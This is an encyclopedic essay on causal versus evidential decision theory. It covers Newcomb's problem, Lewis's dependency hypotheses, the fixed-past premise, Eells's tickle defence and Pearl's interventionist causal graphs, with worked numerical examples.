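# Causal decision theory and the claim that a choice cannot bear on the past

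## Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory, 1969–1981

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything that bears on the outcome. Causal decision theory, one of its main schools, is the view that she should choose the act whose expected causal effects are best. Since effects do not ordinarily come before their causes, its defenders treat the past as the same whichever act she chooses. Nobody has reason to object to this assumption for most choices, but it is open to dispute when an earlier event correlates with the choice, for instance because someone has predicted what the agent will do and arranged the rewards to match.

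Two rival views treat such correlations differently. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news if she learned she had done it. Under logical decision theories, which are more recent, she should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in a predictor's earlier calculation. The sides disagree over whether a choice can bear non-causally on the past in a way that a rational agent should take into account, but hardly anyone believes that a choice causes anything in the past.

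### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle behind the dispute in 1960. Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969), where he asked them to imagine a being in whose power to predict their choices they had "enormous confidence". The agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing or left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

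| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick gave an argument for each choice. The argument for two-boxing is that it brings $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. If it is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, and if it is not, $1,000 rather than nothing. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning that it does better in every possible state of the world, and taking a dominated option looks foolish. The argument for one-boxing is that, because the predictor is so accurate, people who take one box nearly always leave with a million and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand, so the expected return on one-boxing is far higher.

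Schmidtz and Wright, in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, trace the conflict to how the possible states of the world are divided. The columns of the payoff table can be relabelled "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong" without changing the payoffs. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if the predictor is wrong. Two-boxing yields $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if the predictor is wrong, so neither option dominates. If the predictor is 90% likely to be right, one-boxing looks like a 90% chance of $1,000,000.

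Dominance reasoning is not safe under every division into states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning needs states that are independent of the acts, and Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that the whole disagreement is about what "independent" means here. The original table is acceptable if it means that the act has no causal influence on the state. But if it means that the act is no evidence about the state, the table is as faulty as the student's, because one-boxing is excellent evidence that the million is there.

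Nozick's own test case, as Schmidtz and Wright retell it, favours the causal reading. Joe knows that his father is either Stu or Tom. Stu died of a heritable disease that is genetically linked to an inclination towards academic life; Tom had neither. Joe would rather be an academic, but he notices that if he becomes an athlete he is less likely to be Stu's son, and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that ground, since nothing Joe does now can affect who his father is. Most readers agree about Joe, but far fewer agree that the same reasoning applies to the million in Newcomb's problem. Nozick reported in 1969 that almost everyone found the answer to the problem obvious but that they split about evenly over which answer was right. In the most recent PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, from 2020, 39.0% favoured two-boxing, 31.2% favoured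 one-boxing, and the rest endorsed neither.

### Expected utility and the evidential formula

A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. In Newcomb's problem, dollar amounts can serve as utilities. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Evidential and causal decision theorists both recommend the act with the highest expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use.

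Evidential decision theorists use conditional probabilities. P(S | A), the probability of a state S given an act A, is the probability that S and A are both true divided by the probability that A is true. It measures how confident one should be in S after learning A. The evidential value of an act is then

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S),

where the sum runs over the possible states and u(A & S) is the utility of doing A when S holds. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in 1965. He saw no effective difference between preferring something as a piece of news and preferring it as an act, because, in a phrase that *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* quotes, "you make the news".

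Take a predictor who is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. The values are

V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and one-boxing wins by a wide margin. Nothing so impressive as 99% is necessary, though. For a predictor of accuracy p, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The two are equal, at $500,500, when p is 0.5005. Above 50.05%, evidential decision theorists take one box.

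David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived the general form of this threshold. Accuracy must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by that of the large one. This result weakens the objection that Newcomb's problem is science fiction. Lewis pointed out that two people facing the same choice in separate rooms can replace the predictor. Each may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example in game theory in which each of two people does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If one person thinks the other is even slightly like them, their own declining is evidence that the other will decline.

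Lewis also described the best kind of predictor he could think of, a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or marks on paper. Lewis would still take the thousand, however reliable the replica, because taking it would not affect whether he got the million. Logical decision theorists later started from the same replica and reached the opposite conclusion.

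### The causal formula

Robert Stalnaker had sketched a way to formalise Lewis's attitude seven years earlier, in a letter of May 1972 later published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He proposed keeping the rule of maximising expected utility but replacing P(S | A) with the probability of a counterfactual conditional, "if I were to do A, S would hold". An act can be evidence for a good state without contributing to it, and Stalnaker thought it irrational to count such evidence as a reason to act. In Newcomb's problem the prediction has already been made. If the million is in the box, it would be there whether the agent took one box or both, so the two conditionals have the same probability and two-boxing has the higher expected utility.

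Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this idea and published it in 1978. They distinguished the evidential quantity V, which they took to measure how welcome the news of an act would be, from a causal quantity U, which measures how effective the act is in getting what the agent wants. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, reports that they defined causal independence using counterfactuals. A state is causally independent of the choice between A and B just when "the state would hold if the agent did A" and "the state would hold if the agent did B" are both true or both false. Dominance reasoning is safe when the states are causally independent of the choice in this sense.

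The approach has a weak spot where chance comes in. If I do not flip a coin, it may be neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, and then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the probabilities of the conditionals need not add up to one. Lewis (1981), in *Causal Decision Theory*, avoided the difficulty by putting the causal information into the states themselves. A *dependency hypothesis*, K, is a maximally specific claim about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The agent is usually unsure which dependency hypothesis is true, so she spreads her credence, her degree of belief, over all of them. The value of an act is

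U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A).

Two hypotheses are enough for Newcomb's problem. On one of them the box is full: the agent gets a million whatever she does, and $1,000 more if she takes both boxes. On the other it is empty: she gets nothing from it whatever she does, and $1,000 if she takes both. Let q be her credence that the box is full. Then

U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000q

U(two-boxing) = 1,001,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

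and two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000, whatever q may be.

| Credence that the box is full | U(one-boxing) | U(two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

An evidential decision theorist can use the same two hypotheses and the same payoffs as Lewis. In this problem, the only difference is that she uses P(K | A) where Lewis used P(K). Lewis thought he was entitled to leave out the act because, he argued, an agent may wonder which things she can influence but cannot rationally doubt that the dependency hypotheses are outside her influence.

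Lewis argues against the evidential formula with a simpler case. Someone offers you a small good. You may also suffer a great evil, and you are convinced that nothing you do now affects whether you suffer it. An earlier condition, which you also cannot control, tends both to make people accept the good and to cause the evil. If accepting raises your credence in the evil by more than g/e, the size of the good divided by the size of the evil, evidential decision theory recommends declining. (In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, two-boxing raises the probability of missing the million by 0.98, and g/e is 0.001.) Declining only spares you the bad news and does nothing to prevent the evil. Like Stalnaker, Lewis thought of this as acting like an ostrich, and he took it to refute any theory that endorses it.

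The argument will convince anyone who already thinks that the earlier condition should count as equally likely whether one accepts or declines. To someone who doubts this, it restates the disagreement while describing one side less favorably. Lewis acknowledged at the start of his paper that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed with him about which choice is rational.

Schwarz gives a stronger argument against one-boxing. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would bring you more money. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so you already know what her advice will be. One-boxers have to explain why you should not act on advice that is certain to be the same either way. Their position also has an odd consequence. Someone who follows evidential decision theory would pay £500 not to see inside the box, because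 she knows that she would take both boxes if she did. One-boxers usually answer that they end up richer. Whether ending up richer shows that a theory is right is a separate dispute, which became heated much later.

### Counterfactuals that run backwards

Stalnaker's formula favors two-boxing only on one reading of its conditionals. Suppose the agent reasons, plausibly enough, "If I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the million would be there." If she gives this conditional a probability of 99% in the formula, one-boxing is again worth $990,000 and the causal calculation becomes the evidential one. Causal decision theorists therefore need a reason to exclude such conditionals.

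Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, discussed back-tracking counterfactuals, in which a different present would require a different past. He borrowed an example. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis accepted that people can be talked into the second conclusion, but he thought they soon return to the first, because counterfactuals are vague and people ordinarily settle the vagueness by keeping the past as it was. On the ordinary reading, one imagines a world exactly like the actual one until shortly before the act, introduces the different act with as little disturbance as possible, and lets events unfold by the actual laws of nature. If Jim asked,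 he would somehow have overcome his pride despite the quarrel.

Lewis allowed exceptions to the recipe. The moments just before the act may have to differ a little, or else a match lying a foot from the matchbox would have to cross that distance instantly to strike. He also did not want to rule out time travel by definition, so he regarded the recipe as a useful rule for ordinary cases and looked for a more general analysis of counterfactuals from which the difference between past and future would follow. Elga later argued in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that Lewis's general analysis does not produce that difference in many ordinary cases.

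Even if the analysis works, it does not by itself settle how someone in front of two boxes ought to deliberate. Lewis held that back-tracking counterfactuals can be true in a context that favours them, and that everyday talk mostly does not favour them. That is an observation about how people speak, so a causal decision theorist also needs a principle about choice.

### The fixed-past premise

The fixed-past premise is the principle that an agent comparing options must give every claim about the past the same probability under each option. Let P_A and P_B be the probabilities she uses to evaluate options A and B. Then P_A(H) = P_B(H) for every claim H about times before the choice.

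Evidential decision theorists reject the premise. With a 99% accurate predictor, they evaluate one-boxing as if the box is 99% likely to be full, and two-boxing as if it is 1% likely to be full. Causal decision theorists use the same probability, q, for both. Under Lewis's formula, the same is true of any past fact that affects the payoff, because the dependency hypotheses settle such facts. The premise is slightly stronger than Lewis's view of counterfactuals, which allowed exceptions for time travel and for the last moments before an act. For Lewis, it was also one instance of a wider rule that holds constant everything the agent does not influence. The past is the largest and least disputed part of this, but Lewis remarked that the prediction in Newcomb's problem could just as well be made during or after the choice, provided the agent has no effect on it.

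The fact that the past cannot be changed does not support the premise, though people often cite it in defence. Lewis observed that nobody can literally change the future either. Changing the state of affairs at some time would mean making it first one way and then another, and a given moment, past or future, is only ever one way. When we "change the future", we make it the way it will in fact be, where a different act would have made it otherwise. A one-boxer can accept all of this, since she does not imagine that money will materialise in an empty box. She asks what the box would contain, or probably does contain, supposing she takes it alone, and the fact that the past cannot be changed does not settle that question.

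The premise still allows past facts to serve as evidence, and present acts to serve as evidence about the past. The causal decision theorist learns from the predictor's record like anyone else, and after taking both boxes, she should bet heavily that the opaque one is empty. Stalnaker made this point in his letter, and added that she has no cause to regret her choice, since by choosing otherwise she could have changed only the fair betting odds. The premise restricts which probabilities she may use when comparing her options, but not what she may infer before or after the comparison.

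The advice to ignore sunk costs is also different. A sunk cost is an expense that one has already paid and cannot recover, such as the price of a ticket for a play one no longer wants to see. It doesn't affect which option is best because it takes the same amount off every option. Other facts about the past can affect which option is best, even though they are fixed. This is easy to miss in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better whether the opaque box is full or empty.

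Suppose a patient cannot remember whether she took her medicine this morning. One dose makes her well, which is worth 10 to her. No dose leaves her as she is, at 0. A double dose makes her badly ill, at −30. Let q now be her credence that she has already taken it. Taking a tablet is worth 10(1 − q) − 30q, or 10 − 40q, and leaving it is worth 10q. She should take the tablet if q is below 20% and leave it if q is above. She cannot influence whether she took the earlier dose, but it is the only thing she needs to find out, and she has good reason to count the tablets left in the packet. The fixed-past premise is consistent with all of this. It requires only that she use the same value of q to evaluate taking the tablet and leaving it.

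### Screening off

The arguments that came after 1981 require one more notion from probability theory. When air pressure drops, the needle of a barometer falls and a storm often follows. The falling needle is good evidence of a storm but does nothing to cause one. Suppose the pressure is low on half of all days. On those days the needle falls with probability 90% and a storm comes with probability 80%, while on other days the probabilities are 10% and 20%. Suppose also that, on days of either kind, the barometer's errors are unrelated to whether a storm comes. Then someone who sees only the needle should put the probability of a storm at 74% if it has fallen and 26% if it has not.

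Now suppose that she already knows the pressure is low. The probability of a storm is 80%. If she then looks at the barometer and finds that the needle has fallen, it is still 80%, and if the barometer has failed and the needle has not moved, it is 80% all the same. The pressure screens off the storm from the needle. In general, Z *screens off* X from Y when, once Z is known, learning Y leaves the probability of X unchanged:

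P(X | Y & Z) = P(X | Z).

A fact can also screen off a correlation by lying on the path from cause to effect, without being a common cause. *Causal decision theories*, an online explanatory article, gives an example in which the season affects whether a pavement is wet, and wetness alone determines whether it is slippery. Someone who knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about its slipperiness from hearing that it is summer. In both examples, the correlation is real but disappears for someone who knows the screening fact.

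Causal decision theorists treat Newcomb's problem as analogous to the barometer case. The predictor examined some earlier state of the agent, perhaps the condition of her brain, and that state led both to the prediction and, later, to her choice. The state corresponds to the air pressure, her choice to the barometer needle, and the million to the storm. Pushing the needle up by hand does not keep a storm away, and causal decision theorists think taking one box to get the million is equally ineffective. But a barometer reading is uninformative only to someone who already knows the pressure. Likewise, the agent's choice would tell her nothing about the box only if she knew the corresponding fact about herself before she chose, and nothing in Newcomb's story gives her that knowledge.

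## The tickle defence: self-knowledge and screening off in the 1980s

In the early 1980s several philosophers defended evidential decision theory by arguing that a rational agent knows the relevant fact about herself by the time she chooses. Screening off thus entered this dispute on the evidential side, whose defenders had to explain a family of medical cases in which almost everyone agrees with the causal theory.

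### The chewing-gum problem

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives a version with numbers. A study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't. A second study then finds a gene that both inclines people to chew gum and makes them prone to abscesses. The gum itself is mildly protective, because it helps to kill the bacteria responsible. The death rates are:

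| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% | 99% |
| Gene absent | 8% | 11% |

In Yudkowsky's story the first study reported deaths among 90% of chewers and 10% of others, but those headline rates cannot come from this table. The rate for all chewers is an average of 89% and 8%, so it cannot exceed 89%, and for the same reason the rate for everyone else cannot fall below 11%. Assume instead that 90% of chewers and 10% of others carry the gene. Then

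deaths among chewers = 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

deaths among others = 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

Chewers die about four times as often as other people. Yet chewing lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points among carriers and by 3 among non-carriers. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It occurs here because most chewers are carriers.

An evidential decision theorist who knows only these figures seems bound to compare 80.9% with 19.8% and give up gum. A causal decision theorist uses the same credence, g, that she carries the gene when she evaluates either act. Her risk of death is 8 + 81g per cent if she chews and 11 + 88g per cent if she does not, so chewing lowers her risk by 3 + 7g percentage points. If half the population carries the gene, her risk is 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she does not.

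Yudkowsky calls the whole class Solomon's problem, after an example of Gibbard and Harper's. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. Kings who do this are often overthrown, but the act itself doesn't cause the revolts. Uncharismatic kings tend to do it, and their ignoble bearing provokes revolts. In the best-known variant, smoking is harmless and a gene (in many later tellings, a brain lesion) causes both smoking and cancer. Armendt (1983), in *Rational Decision Theory*, already listed "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to evidential theories. Yudkowsky replaced smoking with chewing gum because everyone knows that smoking causes cancer, and it is hard to reason as if it did not.

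### Noticing the craving

Suppose that the gene makes people chew gum only by giving them a craving for it, and that the agent can tell whether she has the craving. Let t be her credence that she carries the gene, given what she has noticed. The craving then screens off the gene from the act, so t is the same whether or not she chews.

She can now apply the evidential formula again. Her risk is 8 + 81t per cent if she chews and 11 + 88t per cent if she does not, which is the causal theorist's comparison with t in place of g. If a craving makes her 95% confident that she has the gene, her risk is about 85% if she chews and 94.6% if she does not. If the lack of a craving leaves her only 5% confident, the risks are about 12% and 15.4%. She should chew in either case, because she has already taken account of the craving or its absence as evidence about the gene, and chewing now only protects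 her.

Philosophers call this the tickle defence, the "tickle" being any inner sign that reveals the hidden cause. Most decisions don't come with a convenient tickle, so Ellery Eells looked for one that every rational agent would have. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, reconstructs his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A common cause can lead a rational agent to the symptomatic act only by giving her beliefs and desires in the light of which that act comes out best.
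2. The agent believes this about herself.
3. By the time she chooses, she knows what her beliefs and desires are.
4. She therefore already has whatever news her act could bring about the common cause.
5. So the evidential value of each act, calculated with this knowledge, equals its causal expected utility.

If T is the fact about her beliefs and desires, step 4 amounts to P(S | A & T) = P(S | T) for each act A and each relevant state S. She can remain unsure whether she has the gene, as long as she already has any evidence about it that her act would provide.

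The defence depends heavily on the first two steps. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, states the assumption more bluntly: the agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and she knows this. If the gene can also influence her choice in some other way, then her act may still be evidence about whether she has the gene, even when she knows all her beliefs and desires.

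### Tentative decisions as evidence

Eells extended the defence to cover people who are poor judges of their own motives. He developed this version, the metatickle defence, further in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation* (1984). An agent who cannot feel the craving can still notice which way she is leaning. She makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about herself, recalculates, and repeats this until her leanings and probabilities stop changing.

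In the gum problem she begins with a risk of 80.9% if she chews and 19.8% if she abstains, so she leans towards abstaining. She notices this and concludes that she probably lacks the gene. If she can learn nothing more about the gene from the choice itself, she is now comparing roughly 8% with 11%, so she changes her mind and leans towards chewing. This new leaning seems to be a sign of the gene, but if she again has nothing more to learn from the choice, the comparison is at worst 89% with 99%. Chewing still has the lower risk, so her decision is stable.

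She may not settle on a choice if her leanings are less informative about the gene. Suppose that, when she leans towards chewing, she still thinks she is 90% likely to have the gene if she chews and 50% likely if she abstains. Chewing then carries a risk of 80.9% and abstaining 55%, so she leans towards abstaining again. That makes her lean towards chewing again, and the cycle repeats. Yudkowsky objects more generally that nothing guarantees the procedure will end.

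### Why Eells took both boxes

The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. If the earlier state that the predictor examined affects the agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, then once she knows those, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. She assigns the same probability to the million being there whichever choice she makes, so taking both boxes has the higher expected utility on the evidential calculation as well as the causal one.

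Eells welcomed this result. In the introduction to his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*, he wrote that he thought two-boxing was correct and disagreed only with philosophers who gave up the evidential rule to get it. If he was right, decision theorists could have all of the causal theory's advice without putting causal notions into the formula. Yudkowsky adds that most decision theorists then favoured two-boxing, so they counted the result in the defence's favour. The result is a serious drawback for someone drawn to evidential decision theory because it recommends one-boxing. Such a person would like to use the defence in the gum case but not in Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky observes that nobody had formalised a theory that does so or explained why one should.

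Newcomb's problem requires more self-knowledge than the gum problem. If the predictor is 99% accurate, the probability of the million is initially 0.98 higher for one-boxing than for two-boxing, and introspection has to bring this gap below 0.001 before two-boxing looks better. In the gum problem, if abstaining would leave the agent 50% confident that she has the gene, chewing could raise her confidence to 58% and still be the better choice.

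The philosopher Brian Skyrms used a model of deliberation to argue that introspection might not provide all the self-knowledge that Newcomb's problem requires. As Huttegger presents it, the agent becomes gradually more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better. The gap between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing is wide while she is undecided, and it shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either act. Suppose, for illustration, that x is her probability of taking both boxes and that the gap is 3.92x(1 − x), which is 0.98 when she is evenly undecided. The acts then tie when x is about 0.03% and again when it is about 99.97%. Between these points one-boxing looks better, so x falls. Below the lower point two-boxing looks better, so x rises. Unless she starts almost certain that she will take both boxes, she ends up about 99.97%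 sure that she will take one, yet, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Eells replied by adding an urge to get the decision made, which pushes the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this urge is not part of the agent's preferences about outcomes, so Eells had in effect devised a new decision theory. Huttegger's own repair seems better. In Skyrms's model, the agent stops deliberating when the acts tie, although her act would still give her some information. If she keeps examining her attitudes, her act gives her slightly less information, two-boxing becomes preferable, and under Huttegger's assumptions she ends up certain to take both boxes. One of those assumptions is that this information keeps decreasing for as long as she deliberates, which Huttegger does not claim always happens.

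### Causes the agent cannot observe

Lewis accepted the defence for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but thought that this limited its interest. Decision theory should also apply to people whose choices have other influences, or who cannot tell how strong their desires are until they act. Suppose the gene gives its carriers no craving but makes them more likely to chew, whatever they think about it. An evidential decision theorist who knows this, and has no other clue to whether she carries the gene, still compares 80.9% with 19.8%, so she will give up chewing even though it protects her.

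Huttegger answers that we should compare the best version of each theory, applied by someone able to use it. Causal decision theory is demanding too, since it requires credences about every relevant causal relationship. This is a fair point, but the causal theorist in this example needs no special insight into herself, because chewing is better for her at every value of g.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Horwich raised a related doubt. An agent may know that her choice results from her beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce it. If she is unsure that she chooses by maximising expected utility, her choice may still give her evidence about the prediction. Eells answered this doubt with the extended version.

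Richard Jeffrey tried building the idea into the decision rule. He called an option ratifiable if, supposing the agent has finally decided on it, no other option looks better. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, goes through Jeffrey's example, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who think alike, in which confessing is the uncooperative act. Once a prisoner has decided on silence, he can already infer that the other probably has too, and confessing would still shorten his own sentence, so only confessing is ratifiable. But Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever might make one prisoner act against his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. The act then provides evidence about the other prisoner that the decision did not, silence becomes the ratifiable option, and Jeffrey conceded that his rule gave the wrong answer.

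In his own counterexample, Sobel grants everything Eells wanted about screening off. You are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure it is sold out. You also believe that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for you to notice, when and only when there is some left, and that you will almost certainly go for popcorn if and only if the signal influences you. You put the chance of popcorn at 5%, or 95% given that you go and 1% given that you stay. Finding popcorn is worth 10, a wasted trip −10, missing available popcorn −5, and staying when there is none 0.

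| | Evidential value | Causal expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 9 | −9 |
| Stay | −0.05 | −0.25 |

As the evidential agent deliberates, going looks better, so she becomes more confident that she will go, and hence that there is popcorn. By the end, her act may give her no further evidence, as Eells predicted, but only because she is already convinced that there is popcorn. This would do no harm in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is better by $1,000 at any credence. But going for popcorn is better only at some credences, and she has arrived at one of them simply by deliberating.

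Eells denied that this was a genuine counterexample, and the example is somewhat strained. If she goes because of a calculation that would come out the same with or without the signal, it is hard to see why she should still treat her going as evidence of the signal. Sobel can reply that she might hold that belief anyway, and that a decision theory has to work with the beliefs the agent has. Sobel (1988), in *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories*, found it plausible that ideal agents who attend to their metatickles would never face a Newcomb problem in which the two theories recommend different acts, but argued that the theories would still diverge in some problems where neither option dominates.

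Some evidential decision theorists prefer not to rely on the tickle defence. The online essay *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?* recommends following the evidence in the medical cases as well as in Newcomb's. It argues that if the statistics hold for people who reason as the agent does, any reasoning that leads her to the act must be as closely associated with the gene as the act is, so she cannot escape the correlation by reasoning. Eells could accept that her reasoning is as good a sign of the gene as her act, and reply that she may therefore already have the evidence when she notices her reasoning. The essay is more convincing when it questions whether the statistics apply to her at all, since the people in the study may have chewed without knowing anything about a gene.

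In Newcomb's problem, the difficult case for the tickle defence is a predictor who knows more about how the agent decides than she does. Huttegger accepts that her self-knowledge then fails to screen off the prediction, and that she may one-box. He describes such an agent as lacking integrity, meaning that she does not take her choice to rest purely on her credences, her utilities and the decision rule she endorses. She is partly an observer of herself. Frank Ramsey had made a much broader claim, that "any possible present volition of ours is (for us) irrelevant to any past event". If Ramsey was right, an agent's choice is never evidence to her about what the predictor did. Eells's argument supports this only for an agent who knows enough about where her choice comes from.

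In his original defence, Eells assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from one another. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), he and Elliott Sober dropped that assumption and relied instead on assumptions about rational deliberation.

Suppose Ann and Beth both carry the gene, and it works through the same craving in both, but only Ann notices the craving. Under evidential decision theory, Ann should chew gum and Beth, if she has only the study to go on, should abstain. Ann gives the gene the same probability whether or not she chews, as the fixed-past premise requires, though she has not adopted that premise as a principle, whereas Beth's probability for the gene depends on which option she takes. The causes of chewing are the same in both women, so the difference must come from what each knows about those causes.

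## The screening-off argument in Pearl's causal graphs, 1990s–2000s

Beth could not treat her chewing as irrelevant to the gene, because she had never noticed her craving. In the 1990s, research on causal modelling seemed to offer her a way around this. She could consider what would follow if something set her act from outside, rather than what she would learn from the news that she had chewed gum. A short proof shows that setting an act does not change the probability of anything the act does not cause. Since acts do not cause past events, the fixed-past premise then looks like a theorem.

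The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces causal modelling to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. It describes two later works as particularly influential: a book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, whose framework dates from 1993, and *Causality* (2000), by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

### Arrows and probabilities

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. The variables with arrows into X are its parents, or direct causes, and any variable reachable from X by following the arrows forwards is an effect of X. "Direct" is relative to the diagram, since adding a variable may reveal an intermediate step.

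The slippery pavement in *Causal decision theories* comes from Pearl's standard example, which has five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Either the rain or the sprinkler can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. No arrow joins the rain to the sprinkler.

The causal Markov condition connects such a diagram to probabilities by assuming that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything that is not its effect. Someone who knows the season therefore learns nothing about the sprinkler from hearing that it is raining. Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, restates the condition as requiring two variables in the graph to be independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or we already have information about something they both affect. The last exception applies if you know that the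 pavement is wet. Learning that the sprinkler was on then makes rain less likely, because the sprinkler already explains the water.

Under the Markov condition, the probability of any complete assignment of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

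In general, writing paᵢ for the values of the parents of Xᵢ,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | paᵢ).

### Seeing and doing

Suppose that half of all days fall in the dry season, and that the sprinkler is on for 80% of dry-season days and 10% of other days. If you see the sprinkler running, you should be about 89% confident that it is the dry season (0.40 divided by 0.45). If you turn it on yourself, you should still be 50% confident, because your turning it on is not evidence about the season.

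Pearl's notation for the second case is do(X = x). An intervention sets a variable from outside the graph and cuts the arrows into it, while every other causal process carries on as before. In the formula, this means deleting one factor:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = xⱼ)) = Π P(xᵢ | paᵢ), taken over every i except j,

for assignments in which Xⱼ has the chosen value, and zero for all others. Randomised trials rely on the same idea. When a coin flip decides who takes a drug, taking it stops being a sign of the patient's education or health insurance.

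The theorem about the past follows from the deleted factor. Divide the variables into X, the effects of X, and the rest, which are its non-effects. No non-effect can have X or an effect of X as a parent, because it would then be an effect of X itself. So the factors for the non-effects never mention X or anything after it. To find the probability of the non-effects alone, add up the product over all the values of the effects, starting with the last in the causal order. Each effect's factor is a complete set of probabilities for one variable, so it sums to 1 and disappears. Only the factors for the non-effects remain. Without the intervention, X's own factor also sums to 1 and disappears, and the same product remains. Hence

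P(H | do(X = x)) = P(H)

for every non-effect H and every value x. If X is the agent's act, and no past event is an effect of it, then every past event has the same probability under each of her options. That is the fixed-past premise, and the route to it through causal graphs is the screening-off argument in its best-known form.

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, says a rational agent should maximise expected utility using the probabilities that result from do(X = x). He argues that ordinary conditional probabilities lead to absurd advice, such as avoiding the doctor to lower one's chance of being seriously ill, or tampering with a barometer to prevent a storm. He holds that causal inference research has "settled this debate" between evidential and causal decision theorists. That research has made the calculations in causal decision theory exact, and it has replaced Lewis's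 appeal to similarity between possible worlds with something people can compute and test. But Eells had already agreed that such advice is wrong while keeping the conditional probabilities, and an evidential decision theorist can accept every line of the proof above and still ask why she should evaluate her own choice as though something had cut it off from its causes.

Glymour and Meek were more conciliatory in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). They thought that much of the debate was misplaced, because both camps could use the evidential formula and differed only over whether to condition on an event E or on an event I, which is an action to bring E about. In a passage that Stern quotes in *Decision and Intervention*, they locate the disagreement in "the causal processes at work in the context of decision making". Causal decision theorists think that an intervention occurs when someone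 decides, and evidential decision theorists disagree.

In this version, the intervention is a variable in the graph, with an arrow into the act and no arrows into the intervention itself. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, applies the Markov condition to this graph. The intervention has no causes in the graph, so it shares none with the predictor's forecast, and neither causes the other. The two must therefore be independent, unless the agent has information about something further down the graph. Pearl's do(X = x) is a different device, which stands for supposing that X has a certain value. It is written after a vertical bar but is not an event on which one conditions, and Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, calls the notation misleading. The two devices give the same numbers in simple cases but are open to different objections.

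### A Newcomb graph

Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* and the textbook chapter *Intervention* both draw Newcomb's problem with the agent's disposition or character as a common cause, with one arrow to the forecast and another to the act. The forecast and the act together determine the payoff.

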